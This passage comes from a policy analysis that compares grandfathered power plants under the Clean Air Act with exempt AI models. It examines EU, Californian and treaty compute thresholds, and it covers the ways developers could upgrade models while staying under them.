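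These results seem to conflict with Bushnell and Wolfram's finding of no effect on emissions, probably because the threat of being sued was concentrated on a few plants. The median plant in Keohane and colleagues' sample had a 7% chance of being sued, and the average plant reduced emissions by a few per cent. Bushnell and Wolfram studied a broader group of plants over a longer period, so a sharp response at a minority of plants would be hard to see in their data.

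According to *The Effectiveness of Litigation as a Policy Instrument* (2019), the lawsuits eventually led to settlements that put a third of the US coal-fired fleet under consent decrees, or court-approved agreements. Pollution dropped sharply at those plants, and fewer people nearby died of heart and lung disease. Electricity prices rose in regulated markets, which suggests that customers paid much of the cost. *Regulatory Spillover and Climate Co-Benefits* reports that the threat of a lawsuit also reduced carbon dioxide emissions, mostly because owners shut coal-fired plants and units.

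Critics of the programme object to this reliance on lawsuits. Reitze (2011), in *New Source Review*, argues that vague requirements and unpredictable enforcement give officials too much say in business decisions, while some of the worst polluters of 1970 were still among the worst in 2011. The settlements suggest that determined enforcement can make up for a vague trigger, but EPA took more than twenty years to try it, which is longer than an AI regime could wait.

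### How little the official review could establish

EPA tried to loosen the rules in 2002 and 2003, which could have helped show what the trigger does. A committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, assessed the changes and concluded that it could not yet estimate their effect on investment or emissions, or even be sure of the direction. Looser rules allow some projects that raise emissions, but they may also encourage owners to replace old equipment with cleaner equipment.

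The committee's preferred method was to compare the 13 states where some or all plants came under the new rules in 2003 with the states that would adopt them later. It expected the necessary data to take until 2009 or 2010, because many states kept their permits on paper and only four of the 13 clearly had electronic records. The committee also calculated that the comparison could reliably detect only differences in investment of about 11% or more, so it would probably have missed one the size of Bushnell and Wolfram's 6.1%.

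Some of the evidence is missing because an owner who drops a project for fear of the permit process files no application, so the regulator has no record of it. A licensing authority would likewise have no record of a safety update that a developer decided against. It could at least avoid the other problems by recording each exempt model's training compute and test results in one format before the regime begins. It could also ask developers about updates they have shelved.

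### Matching the terms

Most parts of the Clean Air Act test have a rough counterpart for AI models. The third column of the table gives the main weakness of each match.

| Power plant | AI model | Main weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Physical change | Retraining the weights or altering the architecture | Retraining needs no building site or shutdown that an outsider could notice |
| Hourly emission rate | Capability per query: how hard a task the model can do in one attempt | The result depends on the test and on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's best performance |
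| Annual tonnage | Capability multiplied by use | Tons add up, but a thousand easy answers do not equal one very hard one |
| Longer operating hours | More inference, the computation spent on running a trained model | More queries resemble longer hours, but more computation per query can also make the model more capable |
| Routine maintenance | Ordinary updates, such as security fixes | A developer can put a security fix and substantial new training into the same release |
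| Threshold for a significant increase, such as 40 tons of sulphur dioxide a year | Smallest gain in capability that counts | Capability has no agreed unit |

The choice between an hourly and an annual measure looks different for AI. If a developer compresses an exempt model so that it costs a third as much to run, and customers then use it three times as often, capability multiplied by use triples while capability per query stays the same. If the developer instead retrains the model so that it can design a dangerous virus, capability per query rises a great deal, even if hardly anyone uses the model.

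Annual tonnage is a suitable measure for air pollution because the damage accumulates. Some AI harms, such as fraud and spam, also accumulate, so the amount of use matters for them. But the worst misuse may need to succeed only once, so a trigger aimed at catastrophic risk should be based on capability per query. That is closer to the hourly measure that power companies wanted under the Clean Air Act than to the annual one that environmental groups defended.

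The exclusion for longer operating hours also needs care, because an AI law that copied it word for word would cover two different cases. In the first, a developer gains customers without changing its model, and it should keep its exemption. In the second, a developer lets the model use ten times as much computation on each question, which may make the answers much better even though the weights are the same.

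Under the Act, EPA has a separate threshold for each pollutant, an approach that would also transfer well to AI. A regulator could set separate thresholds for skill in cyberattacks and in biology, rather than rely on an average score that might hide a large gain in one of them.

The Act also lets an owner keep a plant below the programme's size threshold by accepting a legally binding limit on its emissions. The National Research Council notes that regulators call such a plant a "synthetic minor". Similarly, a developer might keep an exemption after retraining a model by agreeing to offer the model only to vetted customers. That could work for a model on the developer's own servers, but nobody could enforce the limit if the weights were published.

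### Where the comparison fails

Most large fossil-fuel units have monitors that record sulphur dioxide emissions every hour, and an analyst can check the readings against the amount of sulphur in the coal. AI capability has no standard measuring instrument and no comparable independent check. Yet good measurement did not prevent decades of litigation over New Source Review, because the parties argued mainly about which years to compare, what counted as a change and what had caused an increase. A capability trigger would lead to all the same arguments, plus disputes about the measurement itself.

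Software also changes much faster than power plants. Bialek and colleagues cite figures showing that a permit for a new coal boiler took 496 days on average between 2002 and 2014. A developer that updated its model every week would make about 70 updates in 496 days. A regulator could not review each update in advance, and if it compared each one only with the one before, it might never find a significant increase. The baseline would have to be the model as it stood on a fixed date, such as the day the regime began, so that small changes add up. The 24-month average used for power plants would be of little use for a model that may change greatly within a year.

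A power plant is also a single object in a known place, whereas a developer can copy a model at almost no cost and train each copy for a different purpose. The law would have to specify whether every copy inherits the exemption. One reason to exempt old power plants was the cost of refitting them. EPA estimated that a scrubber for a fairly small boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, and each boiler needed its own. A developer that adds a safeguard to a model on its own servers can protect every user at once, so cost is a much weaker reason to exempt those models.

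AI developers also face more competitive pressure to upgrade than power companies do. Electricity from a boiler built in 1955 is as useful to the customer as electricity from a new one, so an exempt plant can stay in business for decades without improving. An exempt AI model that never improves will lose most of its customers once better models appear. Developers are therefore more likely than power companies to look for ways to upgrade an exempt product without losing the exemption, which makes the design of the trigger more important for AI than it was for coal.

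Finally, a power company cannot move a plant abroad to escape a permit. Even a replacement plant usually has to be fairly close to its customers, because power lines have limited capacity and lose energy over distance. The United States could therefore enforce New Source Review without help from other governments. An AI developer, however, can send a model's weights to a data centre in another country within hours and retrain them there. A national law could still apply when the developer sells the upgraded model at home, as the AI Act does in Europe, but it would not stop someone abroad from using the model to attack computers in the country that passed the law.

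## Counting added compute and changes of architecture

A developer can count the computation it adds to a model without testing the model, so an input trigger avoids the hardest measurement problem that AI has and power plants do not. But the count depends on which computation the rules include. Lawmakers must also choose a threshold and decide whose changes count towards it.

### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

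In a dense language model, every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text. The standard estimate of training compute for such a model is:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. D includes repeats. In one of the European Commission's own examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

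Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Later fine-tuning the model on another 100 billion tokens adds 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the original training compute.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts, so N in the formula should be the number of parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting all of them gives about 6 × 10²⁵, roughly eighteen times as much. A law that sets a threshold in FLOP therefore has to specify which parameter count to use.

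Developers can also calculate compute from their hardware, without information about the model's architecture. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds the chips ran, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At half of the chips' peak speed, that comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token than the 6ND formula gives, because the model first has to write the text it learns from. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2N FLOP, and training on it takes another 6N. Developers may also discard many of the model's attempts. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 100 billion tokens of attempted solutions and its developer trains on a tenth of them, generation takes 8 × 10²² FLOP and training takes 2.4 × 10²², for a total of just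 over 10²³. Leaving out generation would undercount the total by more than three-quarters.

### What counts under the European guidelines

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. A provider counts all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities when the model has systemic risk, or when the provider is assessing whether it does. For other models, the provider counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

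Under the broader definition, a provider that trains on private synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written, must include the compute used to generate that data. If it generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it must count the compute for all 100. The Commission does not say how to count reinforcement learning, but this rule seems to cover the attempts that a model writes during it. Under the narrower definition, a provider could argue that generation does not count because it does not itself update any parameters. In the example above, leaving out generation would reduce the total from just over 10²³ FLOP to 2.4 × 10²² FLOP.

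Even the broader definition leaves a good deal out. A provider need not count compute spent on:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave
- failed experiments that only taught its staff something
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- training a parent model whose outputs the new model learns from (distillation).

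The last exclusion can be very large. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model privately generates a trillion tokens, and its developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The developer counts 8 × 10²³ FLOP for generating the text and about 5 × 10²² for training on it, but none of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ used to train the parent model. If the developer had instead merged or copied existing weights to build the new model, it would have had to count the compute behind those weights. The Commission does not explain why a model inherits compute through its weights but not through its training data. One practical reason may be that a company can often estimate the compute behind weights it holds, but may know little about a parent model it uses only through a paid service.

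Providers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%, as long as they document their assumptions. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers must often make the estimate before training ends.

### The one-third rule

Under the Commission's relative threshold, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens would use about 2% of that.

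The European Commission favours a relative threshold because it wants to treat models equally whatever their size. Under the formula, training a model with 400 billion parameters takes fifty times as much compute as training one with 8 billion on the same text, so a fixed threshold would catch much smaller changes to the larger model. The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to involve enough new data to justify new documentation and copyright duties. But it offers no evidence that a model's abilities change significantly at about a third rather than at a tenth or a half.

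A relative threshold also allows the most added compute for the largest models. An outside company could add 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the 400-billion-parameter model without crossing the threshold. A new model trained with that much compute would be presumed to have systemic risk under the AI Act.

If a company modifying a model cannot reasonably be expected to know how much compute the original took, and cannot estimate it, a fixed fallback threshold applies. The fallback is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original has systemic risk. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²), since the Commission generally considers a model that generates language to be general-purpose above 10²³. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the fallback is less than a third of the true threshold, so a company planning a large modification has good reason to find out the real figure.

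The 30% margin matters more here than for a simple total because the rule compares two estimates. If both are wrong by the full margin in opposite directions, a modification that a company reports as exactly a third of the original could be anywhere from 18% to 62%. That range is wide for a legal threshold, but it does little harm while nearly all modifications are far smaller, as they were in 2025. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, assumed at the draft stage that no existing modification was large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties.

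The guidelines call the threshold "indicative", so a smaller modification could still count as significant if it greatly changes what the model can do. The European Commission's FAQ presents the threshold more like a firm cut-off and says most developers who fine-tune models will stay below it. A company that crosses it has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

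### Running totals and the owner's own training

The guidelines do not specify whether to add up the compute from separate modifications. If a company modifies a model five times, using a fifth of the original compute each time, it doubles the total training compute. None of the five modifications crosses the threshold on its own, but a running total would cross it at the second. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total in case the Commission counts that way. It also says the law does not specify who is responsible for modifications below the threshold. Orrick thinks responsibility probably stays with the original provider, which may not know about the changes unless its contracts require customers to report them.

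The rule also requires a decision about who made the change. Many customers fine-tune a model through its owner's online service and never hold the weights. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in such cases, which would often make the owner responsible. Because the one-third rule applies only to outsiders, an owner that makes large modifications for customers might then not meet any trigger. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* puts the 2025 draft's threshold for an owner's own changes at roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. With a fixed threshold that low, fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on little more than a billion tokens would have counted as creating a new model.

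A provider's later training of its own model counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. A provider whose model starts below the threshold must track compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total has passed or will pass it. For example, a provider that trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning has to notify. If an outside company adds the same amount, the total also passes 10²⁵, but the modification uses less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines don't make clear who would then have to notify.

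A running total of compute can bring a small model under stricter rules as the model grows, but it cannot trigger a review of changes to a model already above the threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model started above the threshold, at more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so doubling its compute would not change its status. A regime that exempts large existing models therefore needs a separate measure of what their owners add.

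California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, deals with this by adding a second standard. The Act applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to add 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the original amount, to reach that threshold.

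SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report, a much lighter duty than a licence, before they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act in effect exempts frontier models released before it took effect in January 2026 until their developers deploy a substantially modified version. It does not define "substantially modified", but it requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. A company can update its own definition as training methods change more easily than a legislature can amend a number in a statute. But two companies could make the same change and disagree about whether it counts, and each has an interest in a definition that few changes meet.

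### No new European thresholds in 2026

Neither the one-third rule nor the 10²⁵ threshold appears to have changed in 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold reflected the technology of 2023, and tens of models were expected to pass it within months.

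The July amendment to the AI Act did not address this. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reviews the changes and mentions none to the compute thresholds. The firm gives 2026 dates for the Commission's guidelines, but they are dated 18 July 2025. The Commission could still act without new legislation, since the AI Act lets it adjust the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act, and it can rewrite its guidelines.

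### A fixed cap on retraining old models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, has proposed an absolute limit on the compute used to further train existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much more capable than people. The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP.

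The cap is a response to the number of large models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Governments cannot recall the many whose weights are public, but Scher and colleagues consider it feasible to prevent anyone from modifying them heavily.

The draft also has a lower threshold that works much more like a licence trigger. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP must submit the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. An old model is therefore exempt for runs up to 10²² FLOP and needs permission for runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. The draft bans larger runs. A run of 10²² FLOP would take about a week on 16 H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025.

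The table applies the European and MIRI thresholds to the 400-billion-parameter model and to an 8-billion-parameter model, each trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| | 400 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original training compute | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Fine-tuning as a share of the original | 0.67% | 0.67% |
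| Extra tokens before the one-third rule applies | 5 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Extra tokens before MIRI's approval threshold | 4 billion | 208 billion |
| Extra tokens before MIRI's ban | 42 billion | 2.1 trillion |

Fine-tuning the larger model on 100 billion tokens uses about a fiftieth of the compute that the one-third rule allows, but more than twice what MIRI's cap allows. The same job on the smaller model would not need approval under the MIRI draft. The rules differ because they have different purposes. The Commission is deciding when an outside company should take over a provider's duties, and wants to spare ordinary fine-tuning. MIRI wants to stop the most capable models from improving, so a limit that is strictest for large models suits its purpose. A licensing regime concerned mainly with catastrophic risk has an aim closer to MIRI's, so an absolute threshold would serve it better,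 though not necessarily one as low as 10²³ FLOP.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that limiting capability directly would be preferable. MIRI chose compute because developers can estimate it before training, whereas they learn a model's capabilities only afterwards, when it may be too late. It calls its thresholds a best guess. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and believes the recent rate is faster. After two years at the threefold rate, a developer could match a model that had taken 9 × 10²³ FLOP to train while staying within a cap of 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty tries to slow this trend by restricting research into better training methods. A licensing regime that did not restrict this research would need to lower its threshold regularly.

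Developers can speed up training by storing numbers less precisely, and some might argue that these operations should count for less. Scher and colleagues' draft rules this out by counting either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. The article applies the cap to each "post-training run", but does not specify whether two runs of 6 × 10²² FLOP on the same model would together break it.

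### Thresholds in other treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set no compute threshold because they deal mainly with verification. The other four are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

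| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Specific rule for later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence for modifications that increase capability |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | None given |

The compute thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of a thousand, which shows how little people agree on the level at which models become dangerous. For exempt models, the last column matters more. A threshold for total compute fits them badly, because many are already above it. If the total includes compute used before the agreement, any retraining of the 400-billion-parameter model would bring its total above 10²⁵ FLOP. If it does not, the owner could add almost 10²⁵ FLOP before needing a licence.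 Only the MIRI draft sets a separate threshold for later training. Miotti and colleagues avoid the problem by basing their rule on increases in capability, but regulators would then have to measure those increases.

### Changes of architecture

A compute count does not record changes to the model's structure. An owner can add layers or experts, attach a component that handles images, or lengthen the context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Lawmakers could make such changes a separate trigger. They would be fairly easy to identify, because developers usually record the number of layers, their width and similar details in a short configuration file, and an examiner can compare the old file with the new one. The authority would need a copy of the old file from before the regime began, since many exempt models have no official documentation.

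Deciding which changes are large enough to matter is much harder. A rule that covered any change would catch a developer that added a few entries to the model's vocabulary. It might also catch a common and cheap kind of fine-tuning, in which the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra components, often with less than 1% as many parameters. The law therefore needs a minimum size, but there is no common unit for measuring the different kinds of change.

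The number of parameters is the obvious measure of a change in architecture, and it works reasonably well for added layers. A developer might enlarge a model from 400 billion parameters to 500 billion by inserting copies of some of its layers. Each token of further training then takes about 25% more compute, in line with the 25% increase in parameters. The measure works less well for added experts. Doubling the number of experts can nearly double a model's parameters, but the compute per token barely changes if each token still passes through the same number of experts.

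Counting added parameters is nearly useless for measuring the effect of image input or a longer context. A component that lets a large language model read images may add only about 1% to its parameters, yet the model can then work with diagrams, photographs and computer screens. A developer can often lengthen the context without adding parameters, by adjusting how the model encodes each token's position and training it briefly on long documents.

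A longer context also makes the compute estimate less accurate. The 6ND formula leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, and this work grows with the length of the text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb for its size:

Omitted compute ÷ 6ND ≈ context length ÷ (12 × layer width)

For a model whose layers are 16,384 units wide, the work that the 6ND formula omits adds about 4% when the model trains on texts of 8,192 tokens and about 67% at 131,072 tokens. An owner's 6ND estimate for the longer texts would be well outside the 30% margin. The European Commission warns that the formula suits only some large models, but it tests for "large" by comparing a twelfth of the context length with the total number of parameters instead of the width of the layers. That looks like a slip, because almost every language model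 would pass. The Commission could correct it in the next revision of the guidelines.

Without a common scale, a law could set a separate test for each kind of change, as the Clean Air Act does for pollutants. It might measure added layers and experts as a percentage of parameters, and longer context as a multiple of the original length. New types of input or output need no scale, because a model either handles images or does not. The Commission's definition of a general-purpose model already depends partly on whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The limits would be somewhat arbitrary, and an owner could make several changes that each stayed just below one.

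The MIRI draft instead restricts any run above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved methods, including methods of designing the architecture. MIRI expects the list to cover techniques that existed before the agreement, so inspectors would have to judge only whether a technique is new, not how large a change it makes. This suits a treaty meant to halt research, but it would do little to limit upgrades to exempt models. Developers already know how to add layers, experts and image inputs, so those methods would probably be on the list. The body that keeps the list would also have to decide when a variation on an old method counts as new.

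An architectural trigger would also miss the most common kind of upgrade, since an owner can double a model's training compute without changing its architecture. Conversely, extra layers or experts usually bring little benefit until the owner trains the enlarged model, and the compute count includes that training. Lawmakers could therefore rely on the compute threshold to cover added layers and experts, provided that owners use the new number of parameters when they calculate compute. New modalities and much longer contexts should have their own trigger, because an owner can add them with little compute and they open up uses that nobody considered when the model became exempt. Since the effects of these changes vary so much, the law could reasonably require a report and fresh tests before the authority decides whether the model needs a full licence.

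## Capability gains that a compute trigger misses

A compute trigger is useful only if added compute predicts how much more a model can do. The prediction is fairly good for models trained from scratch. Their error in predicting the next token falls steadily as pre-training compute rises, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows this trend across 231 language models. It also finds a much looser relationship after pre-training, when compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. An exempt model has already finished pre-training, so a compute trigger for it has to rely on this weaker relationship.

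### Large gains from little compute

In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared techniques for improving finished models by asking how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. If C is the compute behind the original model, and C′ is what a model without the technique would need to match the improved one, then:

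Compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the model's score by the same amount as training it with five times the compute would have. Most of the measurable techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
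|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
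| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and maths texts | About 5 in science and technology, more than 67 in maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

At these rates, an owner could use all five techniques and add less than 13% to the original compute, well under the European Commission's threshold of a third.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and do not put much confidence in any single estimate. The gains are often narrow. Training a model on human feedback improved its ability to follow instructions as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it did not improve results on many other language benchmarks. A model released in 2026 already uses most of these techniques, so its owner could not gain as much from them. But narrow gains still matter to a regulator worried about one dangerous skill, and developers keep finding new techniques.

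*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to work out the compute in one case. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning written by a Google model. The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and the fine-tuned model solved 15. The fine-tuned model solved 17 when the researchers also made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped.

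The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second for the closely related H800. At that speed, 7 chip-hours comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at most, since real training runs achieve well under the peak. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) puts the original model's pre-training data at 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that pre-training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

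2.5 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 3.5 × 10²⁴ ≈ 0.0007%

The one-third threshold for this model would be about 46,000 times higher. Counting the Google model's compute makes little difference. The researchers had it answer 59,000 questions before they chose 1,000. Google has not published the model's size, but if it used 100 billion parameters per token and 5,000 tokens per answer, the answers would add 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and bring the total to about 0.002%.

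The choice of examples mattered more than the amount of compute. After training on 1,000 examples picked only to cover a variety of subjects, the model solved 8 problems, no more than the original. With 1,000 picked at random, it solved 11. With all 59,000, it solved 16, but training took 56 times as many chip-hours. A difference of one or two problems out of 30 could be chance, but a difference of seven is less likely to be. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had already learnt to reason in pre-training and that fine-tuning merely activated the ability. Even if they are right, the owner of an exempt model could sell the activated version without a licence.

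### Four ways round a compute threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to raise a model's capability while staying under a limit on training compute. It tests these against the AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations, and California's SB 1047. Only the AI Act is in force. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes.

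An owner can add a lot of compute by fine-tuning a model that started just below a threshold. The AI Act includes fine-tuning in a model's total compute, while the executive order left unclear whether it counted. SB 1047 would have treated a model already above its threshold as a new one once someone fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos do not want regulators to track every small fine-tuning job, so they look for the smallest amount of compute that brings a detectable improvement. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, cutting a model's prediction error by 2% takes 14.4% more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos round this up and propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate".

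The 15% threshold has a clearer basis than the Commission's one-third threshold, but it treats fine-tuning as if it were more pre-training on general data. The paper's chart shows marked gains in three families of models fine-tuned with less than 10% of the original compute. A footnote mentions a method that improved performance drastically with 0.1% to 1% of that compute. The 15% rule would catch retraining that an owner disguises as fine-tuning, but it would miss all of these gains.

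A developer can also reuse one model to train another, most often by distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse cuts the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They found no mention of reuse in the AI Act or the executive order, and the Commission's later guidelines don't count the compute used to train the parent model. The s1 model was trained this way, and its score depended heavily on the parent model. When the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite the reasoning for the same 1,000 questions and repeated the training, the score on the 2025 competition rose from 27% to 50%.

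Pistillo and Villalobos propose two changes to deal with model reuse. The first would apply the full rules to any model whose parent is above the threshold, even if the developer never released that parent. An exempt model would then lose its exemption as soon as its owner trained it on a stronger model's answers. This would include a retailer that improved its chatbot with a few thousand such answers, but s1 suggests that lawmakers cannot safely ignore sets that small. The second change would make the threshold ten times lower for reused models. The retailer would keep its exemption, but a tenth of the one-third threshold is about 3%, still thousands of times more than s1 used.

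Expansion means adding new parameters to a trained model and then training the larger model. This takes 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. The AI Act probably counts both the original and the added training, but it doesn't adjust for the saving. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the European threshold for expanded models from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or to 2 × 10²⁴ to account for the largest savings.

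Expansion is less of a problem for a trigger that measures added compute relative to the original model's compute. In the paper's illustrative experiment, an expanded model matched an ordinary one while using about half as much compute. But the small starting model accounted for only 1% of the expanded model's total compute, so the expansion added 99 times the original compute and would have exceeded any relative threshold that regulators have considered.

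Finally, an owner can make a model more capable without changing its weights by using more computation on each request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. General ability then levels off, though maths and coding keep improving. None of the three laws counts inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the excess inference compute into equivalent training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a regulator would treat a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as a 10²⁶ FLOP model if it spends 10¹⁵ FLOP on each request instead of 10¹¹.

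The conversion rate differs between tasks, and the owner pays the extra cost on every request, which limits how far this route is worth taking. The gain also depends on the model's earlier training. For s1, longer thinking brought two more correct answers before the benefit levelled off. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple: An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of the apparent link between thinking time and score in such models to researchers cutting the thinking short rather than extending it. However, models that learnt to think at length through reinforcement learning do exceed their earlier best scores when given more time.

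A simpler rule for exempt models would use the maximum computation the owner allows per request when the regime begins as a baseline, and treat a large increase over it as a change to the model. Serving more customers would not count as a change, just as longer operating hours alone do not count under the Clean Air Act. The rule could not bind people who run published weights on their own machines.

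### One upgrade in several parts

An owner can also stay under a per-modification threshold by splitting an upgrade into parts, even if the law counts every FLOP. If the law measures each update against the previous version of the model, the allowance grows with every release. Ten updates that each add 30% would then multiply the total compute by 1.3¹⁰, or almost 14.

A running total of added compute, measured against the original compute, closes this gap. The total must carry over when the weights pass to another company, because otherwise an owner could reset it to zero by transferring the model to an affiliate.

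Developers can also branch a model by training separate versions from the same weights. Cursor, which makes coding software, built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). For Composer 2.5, it started again from Kimi's weights and followed the same recipe, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Composer 2.5's weights therefore don't contain Composer 2's training, and a running total of added compute should count only the branch that led to the model in question. If a developer later merges two branches, or trains one on the other's outputs, the total should include both.

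Routine maintenance also adds to a running total. Weekly updates that each use 0.1% of the original compute would reach 15% in just under three years. The authority could then test the model and reset the count if it finds no significant gain over the original baseline. But a running total would still miss small, effective runs, since an owner could repeat s1's fine-tuning about 46,000 times before the total reached a third of the original compute.

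### The growing share of reinforcement learning

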